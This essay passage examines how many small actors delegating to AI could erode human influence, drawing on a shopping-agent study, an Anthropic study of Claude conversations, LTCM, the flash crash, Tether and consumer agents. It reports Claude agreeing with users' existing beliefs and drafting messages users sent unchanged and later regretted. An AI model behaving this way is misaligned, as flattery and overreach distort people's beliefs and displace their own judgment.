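Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to find out what such agents choose, as described in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* The store sold eight kinds of product, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, with eight listings of each taken from Amazon. An agent saw the eight listings in two rows of four and had to buy the one that would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions and repeated the test many times with three models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. How often a model chose a product indicated the product's market share if every shopper delegated to that model.

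Claude chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never bought some stapler brands. If shoppers left all these decisions to agents, those brands might sell nothing, even though some people would have preferred them.

Allouah and colleagues then randomly varied prices, ratings, reviews and labels to see what drove the choices. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9%. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this.

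A change to one model can therefore affect many shoppers at once. When the researchers replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. If millions of people had delegated their shopping to it, some sellers would have suddenly lost customers even though shoppers' own preferences hadn't changed.

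Sellers can also take advantage of shared tastes. In another experiment, an AI system rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share in a quarter of the tests, by as much as 24 percentage points, and made no significant difference in the rest. A description that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade most of the others, so the seller doesn't have to persuade customers one at a time as a human salesperson does.

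Having several models on the market reduces the correlation. Columbia Business School says each model in effect creates its own miniature market. Suppose two agents have a correlation of 0.3 if they use the same model and 0 if they don't. If shoppers divide equally among three models, a third of all pairs of agents share a model, so the average correlation is 0.1. With 10,000 agents and s = 1, the standard deviation is again about 0.32. With ten equally popular models it would be about 0.17, still 17 times as high as if the agents were independent.

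The mock store probably exaggerates how alike real agents would be, because Allouah and colleagues told the agents nothing about the shopper. Real people have budgets, allergies and favorite brands. When the researchers told the agents to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges. Instructions that differed from person to person would presumably make purchases more varied.

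The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may have fewer quirks. In simple tests with one correct answer, newer models in the study made fewer mistakes than older ones. But better judgment may not make agents less alike. If one toothpaste is the best choice for a typical person, perfect agents with the same instructions would all buy it.

### Habits and beliefs

People also delegate decisions about their private lives, which sales figures don't record. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

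The researchers consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

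The most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these daily. They consider that figure conservative, since ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. They also found signs that some users had actually adopted distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%). The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

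In some of these conversations, users plainly delegated to Claude. They asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied complete messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send them with little or no change, and came back for the next one. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

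Customers may not press companies to fix this. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who sent feedback.

The 76,000 conversations a day can do a lot of harm to the people in them, but they are 0.076% of the total, and they would change the direction of a society only if they pushed people the same way. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether they did. Claude most often risked distorting someone's view of reality by agreeing with what the person already believed. Such agreement probably makes a suspicious person more suspicious and a grandiose person more grandiose, so it may push people in different directions.

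The study may also leave out much of the delegation that would matter most in aggregate. It counts deference as disempowerment only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values. Suppose a hundred million people accept similar, sensible advice about what to cook and how to write to their boss. Few of these conversations would get a high disempowerment rating, yet together they could make people's habits more alike.

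Sharma and colleagues suggest one way personal habits could affect the wider economy. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If teams that use AI work faster, they could win even if what they produce reflects their members' values less well. More and more important work would then drift away from what people care about. The study did not test this hypothesis.

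### Do small choices cancel out?

One objection is that some households' agents will buy too much rice and others too little, so their mistakes won't matter in total. The formula supports this if the correlation is close to zero and the agents share no bias. None of the three studies estimated the correlation directly.

People's choices are also far from independent. They follow fashions, see the same advertisements and buy bestsellers. Allouah and colleagues note that human shoppers, too, favor products with badges and those at the top of the page, and that the agents were broadly as sensitive to price as people are. The mock store had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show how much more correlated choices would become if agents replaced people. The correlation might even fall, because an agent that reads every listing could be harder to sway with a popular advertisement than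 its owner.

Correlation is not always harmful. If millions of agents moved their owners to a cheaper electricity tariff in the same week, their behavior would be highly correlated but still what their owners wanted. Correlated choices reduce human influence when they follow something other than people's wishes, such as a product's position on the page or a sentence that a seller wrote to influence the model.

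A more serious objection is that if ten thousand shops make the same mistake because they use the same model, the company that supplies the model could correct it everywhere with one update. A regulator would need to deal with only that company. So the small delegations may add up, but the supplier would make the decisive choice.

Evidence from each of the three areas gives this objection some support. Harrington (2024) reports that many German petrol stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems. In Sweden, three of the four major chains used simpler, rule-based pricing algorithms from outside suppliers. A single model update changed what the agents in the mock store bought. Anthropic was able to study 1.5 million private conversations, so such conversations can be monitored to some extent.

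Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, suggested in 2018 that if algorithms promote collusion, the authorities could review and perhaps regulate the outside companies that help build them. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them. An algorithm that punished every price cut would fail, and the authorities would not have to inspect thousands of petrol stations.

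But small actors can behave alike without sharing a supplier. Clark and Ershov don't know whether margins rose in Germany because competing stations used the same algorithm or because different algorithms had learned similar strategies, and they want authorities to take a census of pricing software to find out. In computer simulations, learning algorithms have learned to set high prices without being told to collude. And no supplier can update the copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves.

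Similar economic pressures can also lead people to delegate in similar ways. Cafés in the same city face the same high rents and wages, and can buy the same cheap software. If their owners handed over purchasing, pricing and hiring to twenty unrelated AI models, the decisions might differ from café to café, but people would still be making fewer of them. No single supplier could prevent this by changing its model. A limit would have to apply to all twenty suppliers or to the cafés.

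## The view that a few capable small actors are enough

Small actors could matter even in small numbers if each could affect a whole market. On this view, a city's cafés and hairdressers matter little, but a ten-person company with enough money and capable AI agents could do as much as a large bank. A rule that exempted small organizations would then leave out some of the actors that matter most.

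People have long been able to judge an organization's power roughly by the size of its staff. A railway that wanted to carry more freight had to hire more people, which made the railway easier to see. Staff size is a weaker guide to the power of a firm that borrows most of the money it invests, one whose software does work that would otherwise need employees, or one at the hub of a network, such as a payment company.

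AI could weaken the link further, since one person can direct many agents. Conducting a thousand negotiations at once used to require hundreds of negotiators, and may soon require only computing power. A few AI-based companies already earn unusually high revenue per employee, and some venture-backed firms are among the heaviest spenders on AI. But the best-documented cases of small actors with very large effects come from finance, and they don't involve AI agents.

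### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. It started in 1994 in Greenwich, Connecticut, and its partners included two Nobel laureates in economics and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. According to The Independent's *LTCM starts cost-cutting exercise* (1998), it had 16 partners and a worldwide staff of 178 before cutting 33 jobs in October 1998. It counted as a small business because it had fewer than 500 employees.

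The fund looked for pairs of similar investments whose prices had drifted apart, and bet that the gap would close. *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) describes one such trade. In 1994, US government bonds with 29½ years left to run seemed cheap compared with 30-year bonds. LTCM bought $2 billion of the cheaper bonds and sold short $2 billion of the others, selling borrowed bonds that it would have to buy back later. After six months it had made $25 million. That was only 1.25% of $2 billion, but about twice the $12 million of capital the fund had tied up in the trade. A price move of 0.6% in the wrong direction would have lost the whole $12 million.

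LTCM ran the entire fund in a similar way. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), found that the fund had $4.8 billion in capital at the start of 1998 and over $125 billion in assets at the end of that August. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was therefore about 26. Per employee, LTCM had about $27 million in capital and $700 million in assets. Most hedge funds at the time had leverage below 2, which would have given LTCM less than $54 million in assets per employee. The fund also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. Face value greatly overstates how much a fund could lose on such contracts, but it gives some idea of how many other firms' positions depended on LTCM's.

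The fund could grow so large only because banks and securities firms lent to it on easy terms. It often paid no initial margin, the deposit that lenders normally demand in case a trade goes wrong. When LTCM first asked the Swiss bank UBS for credit, the bank's credit staff advised against it, but Siconolfi and colleagues recount that executives pressed them until they agreed. Some firms refused to deal with a fund that disclosed so little about its strategy, but this made little difference because competitors wanted the business.

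On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and suspended payments on its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest bonds, and price gaps widened when LTCM had expected them to close. The fund had spread its money over many countries but had made much the same bet in each, so its losses came all at once. It lost $550 million on August 21 alone, according to Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*. By the end of the month it had $2.3 billion in capital left, and its leverage had risen to about 54.

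William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent a team to LTCM's offices on Sunday, September 20. McDonough (1998), in *Statement by William J. McDonough*, told Congress that the fund's positions were much larger than others in the market had imagined. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners might lose $3 billion to $5 billion between them, which they could have survived. McDonough was more worried that if the fund defaulted, more than 75 firms would rush to close their trades with it at the same time. Prices would then move sharply against investors who had never dealt with LTCM, some credit markets might stop working for a day or more, and American businesses would have to pay more to borrow.

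The New York Fed had no legal authority over hedge funds, but it could bring the creditors together. On September 23, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90% of it. They used no public money. Since LTCM never defaulted, nobody knows how much damage a default would have done. McDonough said he might have judged the danger differently if markets had not already been under strain.

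The case also gives some support to the hopeful view. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared the fund with four large securities firms. The derivatives figures are from August 1998 for LTCM and late 1998 for the securities firms.

| Firm | Assets per dollar of capital | Face value of derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| LTCM | $28 | $1.4 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | $34 | $3.4 trillion |
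| Lehman Brothers | $28 | $2.4 trillion |
| Merrill Lynch | $30 | $3.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley Dean Witter | $22 | $2.9 trillion |

LTCM held only about a tenth as much in derivatives as these five firms. The American securities regulator thought the large firms had less volatile assets than LTCM and more sources of income. But Lehman Brothers failed ten years later and did far more damage than LTCM. Someone who could watch only the large firms would have been watching most of the risk.

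LTCM also changed how other firms behaved, which matters more for disempowerment than the size of its losses. It had fewer than 200 employees, but its early profits attracted imitators, including much larger firms. Siconolfi and colleagues report that this competition made LTCM's usual trades less profitable. The fund responded by moving into riskier ones, such as bets on company takeovers. By September 1998, the Federal Reserve was also worried that other firms with similar positions might have to sell at the same time.

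### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in value. The index ended the day down 348 points.

Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their explanation less than five months later. They traced the crash to one large investor's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The regulators didn't name the seller, but news organizations widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not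 meant to disrupt the market.

The seller had delegated the timing of the sale to an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though there were few new buyers.

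FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' figures for the 13 minutes before prices hit bottom at 2:45 p.m. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Fundamental sellers, who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than just trade in and out, sold about 80,000 net, including the algorithm's sales. Fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm, fundamental sellers would have sold about 45,000, slightly fewer than buyers wanted. This calculation is crude, because a smaller fall in prices might have led others to sell less and buy less.

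CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, disputed the regulators' account, pointing out that the seller was legitimately protecting a $75 billion portfolio and made up less than 9% of trading while its orders went through. But the algorithm was programmed to keep its share small, and a small share of very heavy trading can still be a lot of selling. A better reason to doubt the regulators' account is that the same algorithm later sold even faster without pushing prices down, once enough buyers had returned. After the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, prices began to recover, and the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes while the market was rising.

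*The Flash Crash*, a study based on records of each account's trades, also pointed to an imbalance between fundamental buyers and sellers. It found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had behaved much as they had on the three previous days. The traders who eventually bought what the fundamental sellers were offering demanded a huge discount.

So far, the crash supports the hopeful view. A large, auditable company made the delegation that seems to have mattered most, and regulators worked out what it had done. But they did so only after the crash, and the company's records didn't slow the algorithm.

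In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded alone from his parents' house in west London, with contributing to the crash. They alleged that his software had placed large orders to sell E-minis and repeatedly changed or canceled them before anyone could accept. Other traders would see what looked like heavy selling and lower their prices, and he could profit from the fall. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. Prosecutors said his orders had at times made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders on the day of the crash.

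Researchers dispute how much Sarao contributed to the crash. He had used the same tactic on other days without causing one, and he switched off his program a few minutes before prices hit bottom. He may have made the market more fragile but been unable to bring it down alone. If so, the large company and Sarao, who traded from home, each needed the other's orders, or at least a nervous market, to have such an effect. A regulator who watched only large sellers would have found the company's sales, which involved more money, but missed Sarao's illegal orders.

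### Tether

Tether is a company that handles very large sums with few staff. Press reports in recent years have put its staff in the low hundreds. It issues USDT, the largest stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token that is meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar, because the issuer promises to exchange it for that amount. Customers buy the tokens from Tether with dollars, which Tether then invests.

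Tether had about $191.45 billion in assets on September 30, 2026, including $132.4 billion in short-term US government debt, according to 品傳媒's *Tether第三季淨營業利潤15億美元 超額儲備近倍增至79.5億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. It owed about $183.5 billion, nearly all of it to holders of its tokens. Even if Tether had 500 employees, it would have had about $380 million in assets per employee.

Tether owned about $7.95 billion more than it owed. Its assets were about 24 times this cushion, close to LTCM's ratio at the start of 1998. Tether's assets were much safer overall than LTCM's, since nearly three quarters were cash and short-term holdings. But it held $27.45 billion in gold and bitcoin, and a 29% fall in both would eliminate the cushion if nothing else changed.

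For years, outsiders assessing Tether had to rely on attestations, in which an accounting firm checks a company's figures for a single date. Kharif (2026), in *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*, reported in August that Tether said it had received its first full independent audit, about 12 years after launching its token in 2014.

Questions remain even after the audit. In November, Tether's chief executive said the company held 50,000 more bitcoin than its reserve report showed, according to *Tether Says It Holds 150,000 Bitcoin* (Daodu, 2026). At the price used in that report, the extra coins were worth about $4.2 billion, more than half the cushion. The accountants' report covers only Tether International, so the coins may belong to another company in the group. In that case, token holders may not be able to count on them if the reserves fall short.

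Tether's power also comes from its position in the network. After hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance in 2026, Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion in related assets, according to 品傳媒. It can freeze other people's tokens too. If Tether let an AI system decide which tokens to freeze, a firm with few employees would be delegating decisions that affect users all over the world, and a rule based on staff numbers could miss it.

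### Does the argument work outside finance?

A fund can grow almost immediately by borrowing. It can buy bonds, use them as collateral for a loan, and buy more bonds with the money, all without hiring anyone. A hospital that wants to treat twice as many patients needs more wards, equipment and licensed nurses. A manufacturer needs a site and machines for a new factory, and a power company may wait years for permission to build a line. AI agents could speed up the planning, but a ten-person firm couldn't take over a country's hospitals in a week the way a fund might take over a large part of a bond market.

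Software is an exception, because copying it costs almost nothing. In 2016, a programmer withdrew left-pad, a free 11-line piece of code, from a public library, and thousands of software projects that depended on it stopped working properly. The company that ran the library restored the code within hours. A small firm that supplied scheduling software to hundreds of hospitals could likewise affect many patients. But the hospitals would still be large organizations with records, and a regulator could ask them which software they used and who checked its decisions.

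The cases from finance also involve the power to cause a crash, while people worried about gradual disempowerment are concerned with the power to steer an economy. Share prices recovered on the afternoon of the flash crash, and the same people and institutions made the important decisions the next day. LTCM's creditors took control of it after a few weeks of losses. A small actor would have a more lasting effect if it forced others to change how they worked.

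Suppose a ten-person insurance company lets its AI agents settle claims in two minutes, with no human review. Large insurers might drop their own reviews to keep up, like the rivals of the freight broker that quoted prices in seconds. Even if the new company never had more than 5% of the market, it would then have changed how the rest of the market made decisions. This could happen in many industries, but usually more slowly than in finance. The insurer, for example, would need a license and capital to pay claims, and it couldn't take its rivals' customers until their policies came up for renewal.

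### Would anyone notice in time?

Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that small actors don't stay hidden once they succeed. The ten-person insurer needs a bank, reinsurers to share its risks, and customers who have heard of it. LTCM needed the investment bank Bear Stearns to process its trades and dozens of firms to trade with. Even Sarao needed a broker and an exchange that recorded his orders. A regulator could therefore find an important small actor through the large organizations that actor dealt with, without searching millions of homes and small firms.

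LTCM was visible in this sense for months before the rescue, but that didn't help much. GAO found that the CFTC received a financial report from the fund in March 1998 that showed its leverage and huge derivatives positions. The agency saw nothing in it to question. A Federal Reserve survey of large banks that winter had also identified LTCM as a large hedge fund, but the banks appeared to have adequate controls. None of the regulators thought their information was important enough to share with the others.

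The way regulators measured risk made LTCM look small. Bank examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures after subtracting collateral, and LTCM wasn't among them because it had usually posted collateral. Nor was it on the lists of their 20 biggest exposures, also after collateral, that large securities firms voluntarily gave regulators. If the fund's $1.4 trillion in derivatives had been divided equally among 75 firms, each would have seen less than $19 billion, compared with Goldman Sachs's $3.4 trillion. Seeing LTCM's full size required adding up its positions across firms, and nobody did that until the fund was days from collapse. Regulators could have done better with the information they had, but GAO doubted that even full coordination would have been enough.

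Discovery took longer in the other cases. Prosecutors charged Sarao nearly five years after the flash crash, although the exchange had recorded his orders from the start. Tether grew to owe more than $180 billion before it announced a full audit. Records at large organizations make it possible to find a small actor, but someone still has to know what to look for.

Late discovery did limited harm in the first two cases because the damage was easy to contain. LTCM's creditors could take over its investments in a few days, and a five-second pause helped stop the flash crash. The damage in the insurance example would be harder to contain, even though everyone could see from the beginning what the new company was doing. Its conduct might be legal, and by the time regulators decided they wanted human reviews, its large rivals might have dismissed the people who knew how to do them. A rule that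 applied only to large insurers would put those firms at a further disadvantage, since they would have to keep paying reviewers while their small competitor did not.

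## The view that the intermediaries are what matters

According to a fourth view, the size of whoever delegates to AI matters little, as long as the delegation passes through a few companies that regulators can audit. For example, a ten-person insurer that lets AI agents settle claims would probably rent its AI from a model provider, run its software on a cloud company's servers and pay its customers through a bank. A household whose agent orders the groceries depends on similar companies.

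These companies are mostly large, so this view resembles the hopeful one, but it calls for a different rule. A rule about how large organizations make their own decisions would cover how Meta chooses whom to hire, but not what Meta's customers let its AI agent buy. A rule for intermediaries would cover those purchases too, even though each customer is a small actor.

### Agents that act for households

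Meta released a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed later that month with agents called Dots. These agents can read a person's email, search websites and buy things, and they keep working after the person closes the app. They act for households but run on the companies' servers.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October 21, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. But many people who set up an agent don't come to rely on it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal figures, that a few weeks after the launch just over 4 million people used Muse each week and about 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction.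 OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable number for Dots.

These agents still handle very little of the economy. If all 10 million people made one $200 purchase a month through Muse, that would be $24 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of American consumer spending. But the number of users could grow quickly. Muse has a free version, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month on December 2. Individuals previously needed a $100 plan. Large organizations use the same product, which is on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. One provider's rules can therefore govern both what a bank delegates and what a bank clerk delegates at home.

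With its owner's permission, a Dot can log in to websites using saved passwords. In the United States it can also pay for things, but the owner has to approve every purchase, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Muse can carry out low-risk tasks without approval but has to ask the user before it does anything consequential. A separate system called Sentinel, which stands between Muse and the internet, enforces this rule, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026).

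Meta has to decide which decisions are consequential enough to need a person's sign-off. If it raised that threshold, millions of people would stop making some decisions without having chosen to delegate them. OpenAI can also change the judgment behind all its users' agents at once. In November it began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than its best one. Perhaps the best reason to watch intermediaries is that two companies already set the rules on human sign-off for millions of households, and a regulator that wanted stricter rules could start with them.

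### What each layer can see and refuse

The model provider usually sees the most. It receives the user's instructions, and when it also runs the agent, it can record which websites the agent visited, what the agent proposed and what the user approved. Meta says everything Muse does leaves an audit trail. Such records could help show whether users check what they approve. If people typically approved a $200 purchase within a second, they probably weren't checking it, much like the doctors at Cigna. A provider can also refuse a request, require human sign-off or close an account.

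One provider may see most of what a household delegates. Only 13% of American consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude ever add a second AI product, according to PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026). People may still use several free products.

Cloud companies see less of how their customers use AI. Meta runs Muse on its own infrastructure, so it has no separate cloud company to ask. But suppose a hotel rents servers and runs an open-weight model on them to set room prices. The cloud company knows who the hotel is, which chips it rents and how heavily it uses them. It usually can't tell whether the servers are pricing rooms or editing videos unless it inspects what is running on them, and its contract or the hotel's encryption may prevent that. It could close the hotel's account, but this might also shut down the booking system.

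App stores control how an agent reaches people's phones. Muse topped Apple's App Store rankings within 10 days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). Apple and Google review apps and can remove them, so they could require every agent to meet some standard, such as asking before it spends money. They know who has installed Muse, but the agent runs on Meta's servers, so the stores wouldn't normally see what it buys. Removing the app wouldn't stop people from using Muse, because it also runs in a web browser.

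Banks and payment networks see who paid whom, how much and when, but often not what the person bought. They can decline a payment, cap spending or freeze an account. Muse pays through the payment company Stripe, and Osmonbekov reports that people bought so much in the first week that Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits. Those limits were presumably meant to control financial risk, but a regulator could require similar ones to slow delegation.

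Large online stores can refuse agents too. Amazon quickly blocked Muse from its site, citing data security, according to ClawBeat's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1* (2026), a summary of an industry newsletter.

### The evidence from taxes

Tax authorities have long relied on intermediaries, and the IRS has measured how well people report their income with and without them. An American employer tells both the worker and the IRS how much it paid her. It also withholds tax, sending part of her wages to the government before she gets the rest. A bank reports the interest it pays her but usually doesn't withhold tax. If she works for herself as a plumber, most of her customers report nothing.

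The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) compares how much of each kind of income people misreport. The misreporting rate is the income they left out, minus any they overstated, as a percentage of what they should have reported. (The calculation treats losses as positive amounts.)

| Income | What third parties do | Share misreported | Projected underreported tax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
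| Wages, salaries and tips | Report it and withhold tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and some benefits | Report it | 6% | $22 billion |
| Profits of sole proprietors and farms, rents and some other income | Report little or nothing | 55% | $179 billion |

Income that third parties report only in part, such as capital gains and partnership profits, accounted for another $71 billion. Across all taxes, the IRS projected that taxpayers would fail to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, or 15% of what they owed, and would eventually pay $90 billion of it. Johnson, a former chief data officer of the IRS, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that these are still the latest figures because the IRS has delayed the update due in fall 2025. The misreporting rates come from audits for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumed that people's behavior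 hadn't changed since.

The figures support the worry that many small, unmonitored actors can have a large combined effect. Sole proprietors, who each own an unincorporated business alone, underreported $117 billion in income tax, compared with $25 billion for corporations with at least $10 million in assets. However, the IRS warns that it lacks the data to capture all corporate noncompliance.

But an employee is also a small actor, and employees report their wages almost perfectly. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) says third-party reports work because the IRS can compare them with tax returns, and because taxpayers are more likely to be honest when they know it can. So the IRS doesn't need to investigate every employee. At the average misreporting rates, a cleaner who earned $40,000 on a hotel's payroll would misreport $400, while one who earned the same amount working for herself would misreport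 $22,000.

The intermediaries don't have to be large. The United States has about 6.4 million small businesses with employees, according to the Small Business Administration, and each is supposed to report the wages it pays. A regulator of personal agents would deal with far fewer companies.

Intermediaries may achieve most of what they can just by keeping records, since taxpayers already misreport little of the income that third parties report, even when no tax is withheld. A provider that only recorded an agent's purchases would resemble a bank reporting interest, while one that blocked each purchase until the owner approved it would be more like an employer withholding tax.

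The comparison probably makes reporting look more effective than it is. An employee can copy her wages from a form, but a plumber has to work out his expenses and may make honest mistakes. GAO notes that the IRS doesn't have enough data to separate mistakes from evasion. People who want to hide income may also choose to work for themselves. And about half of the estimated tax gap comes from a statistical adjustment for what auditors failed to find, so the 55% is uncertain. Still, the difference between 1% and 55% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

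Taxes also differ from delegation in what the government needs to know. The IRS needs to know how much an employer paid, and the employer has that information. A bank that processes an agent's payment knows the amount too, but a regulator of delegation would want to know who made the decision.

### What the intermediaries would miss

Suppose a woman's account shows a $600 payment to an electronics store. Her bank would record the same payment whether she spent a weekend comparing televisions, approved an agent's choice after a glance, or knew nothing about the purchase until the box arrived.

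Payment companies could count agents' purchases if most agents paid through systems made for them. Amazon's cloud business, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard now offer such systems, which let agents buy a single use of a service, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026). But someone who wanted to hide an agent could still give it an ordinary card number.

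People and businesses that run open-weight models on their own machines avoid both the model provider and the cloud company. Their agents will usually still need a bank account or a card to spend much money, which leaves a record with the bank. But of these intermediaries, the bank knows the least about how people make decisions. A stablecoin might let an agent avoid banks, though not always the coin's issuer, since Tether can freeze its tokens.

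Many delegations involve no payment. If a café owner lets a model at home decide which applicants to interview, no bank will have a record of it. When software set prices at German petrol stations, drivers' card records showed what they paid but not how the station set the price. Even a perfect record of payments would contain little information about hiring, pricing or the advice people follow in their private lives.

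An actor can also stay hidden by using many intermediaries, as LTCM did. A trading firm could split its agents among several model providers and its money among several banks, so that each provider and bank would see an unremarkable customer.

These gaps matter more when intermediaries are trying to catch one unusual firm than when they are tracking what millions of ordinary people delegate. Most households have little reason to buy hardware and maintain a model when Muse is free, so their delegations will probably pass through providers that can see them, unless strict rules drive people away. The few capable small actors with something to hide are much harder to watch, because they can afford the hardware and engineers needed to avoid model providers and cloud companies.

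### Privacy and power

Monitoring delegation could be more intrusive than monitoring income. An employer reports what it paid a worker, but the records of that worker's personal agent may include her medical appointments, her debts and a quarrel with her sister. Even for taxation, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that closing the whole tax gap would be very costly and that excessive enforcement can undermine civil liberties.

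Better privacy may also make auditing harder. In September, Meta planned to release a confidential version of Muse later in the year, in which Meta couldn't see what happened in a user's workspace. This would protect people from Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising and for now only promises to keep their conversations away from its advertising systems. But it could leave auditors without the records that make auditing the provider useful.

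An employer reports a worker's total wages for the year on a tax form without describing what she did each day. As a similar compromise, a model provider could report how many purchases its agents made, what share of them people approved and how long people usually took to approve them. A confidential system could perhaps produce these figures without revealing anyone's messages. The figures would help a government see whether people were gradually giving up more decisions, but they wouldn't identify a customer who was using agents to manipulate a market.

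The other drawback is that intermediaries would gain power. Osmonbekov points out that if people let Muse find products for them, Meta will have more influence over which sellers they discover. A legal duty to police agents would give Meta another reason to decide which agents and sellers could take part, and it might be hard to tell a safety decision from a commercial one. Amazon, for example, may have blocked Muse because it was worried about customers' data, but it also has an interest in keeping shoppers on its own site, where it can show them advertisements. A household that relied on one agent for its email, bills and shopping would also have a lot to lose if the provider wrongly closed its account.

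Employers are fairly reliable reporters partly because they can deduct wages from their taxable profits, so hiding wages from the IRS would usually raise their own tax bill. Model providers have different incentives. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it would earn more if people delegated more of their shopping and approved purchases quickly. Meta would also keep the most complete record of how carefully people checked purchases before approving them.

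## Where businesses use and pay for AI now

Nobody counts the decisions that businesses hand to AI. Statisticians ask businesses whether they use AI, payment companies record what businesses spend on it, and AI providers can see how long a model works before a person steps in again. Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, which supports the hopeful view. But the firms that spend the most on it relative to their size are mainly venture-backed technology companies, not the banks and utilities that the hopeful view is about.

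### Use by size of firm

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In spring 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees said they had, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% of those with four or fewer. Use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees, but hadn't changed significantly among smaller ones. About 14% of retailers and 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI.

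Most firms are tiny, so the share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much of the economy uses it. Firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a longer version of the Census survey that ran over the winter. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms had 32% of all employees.

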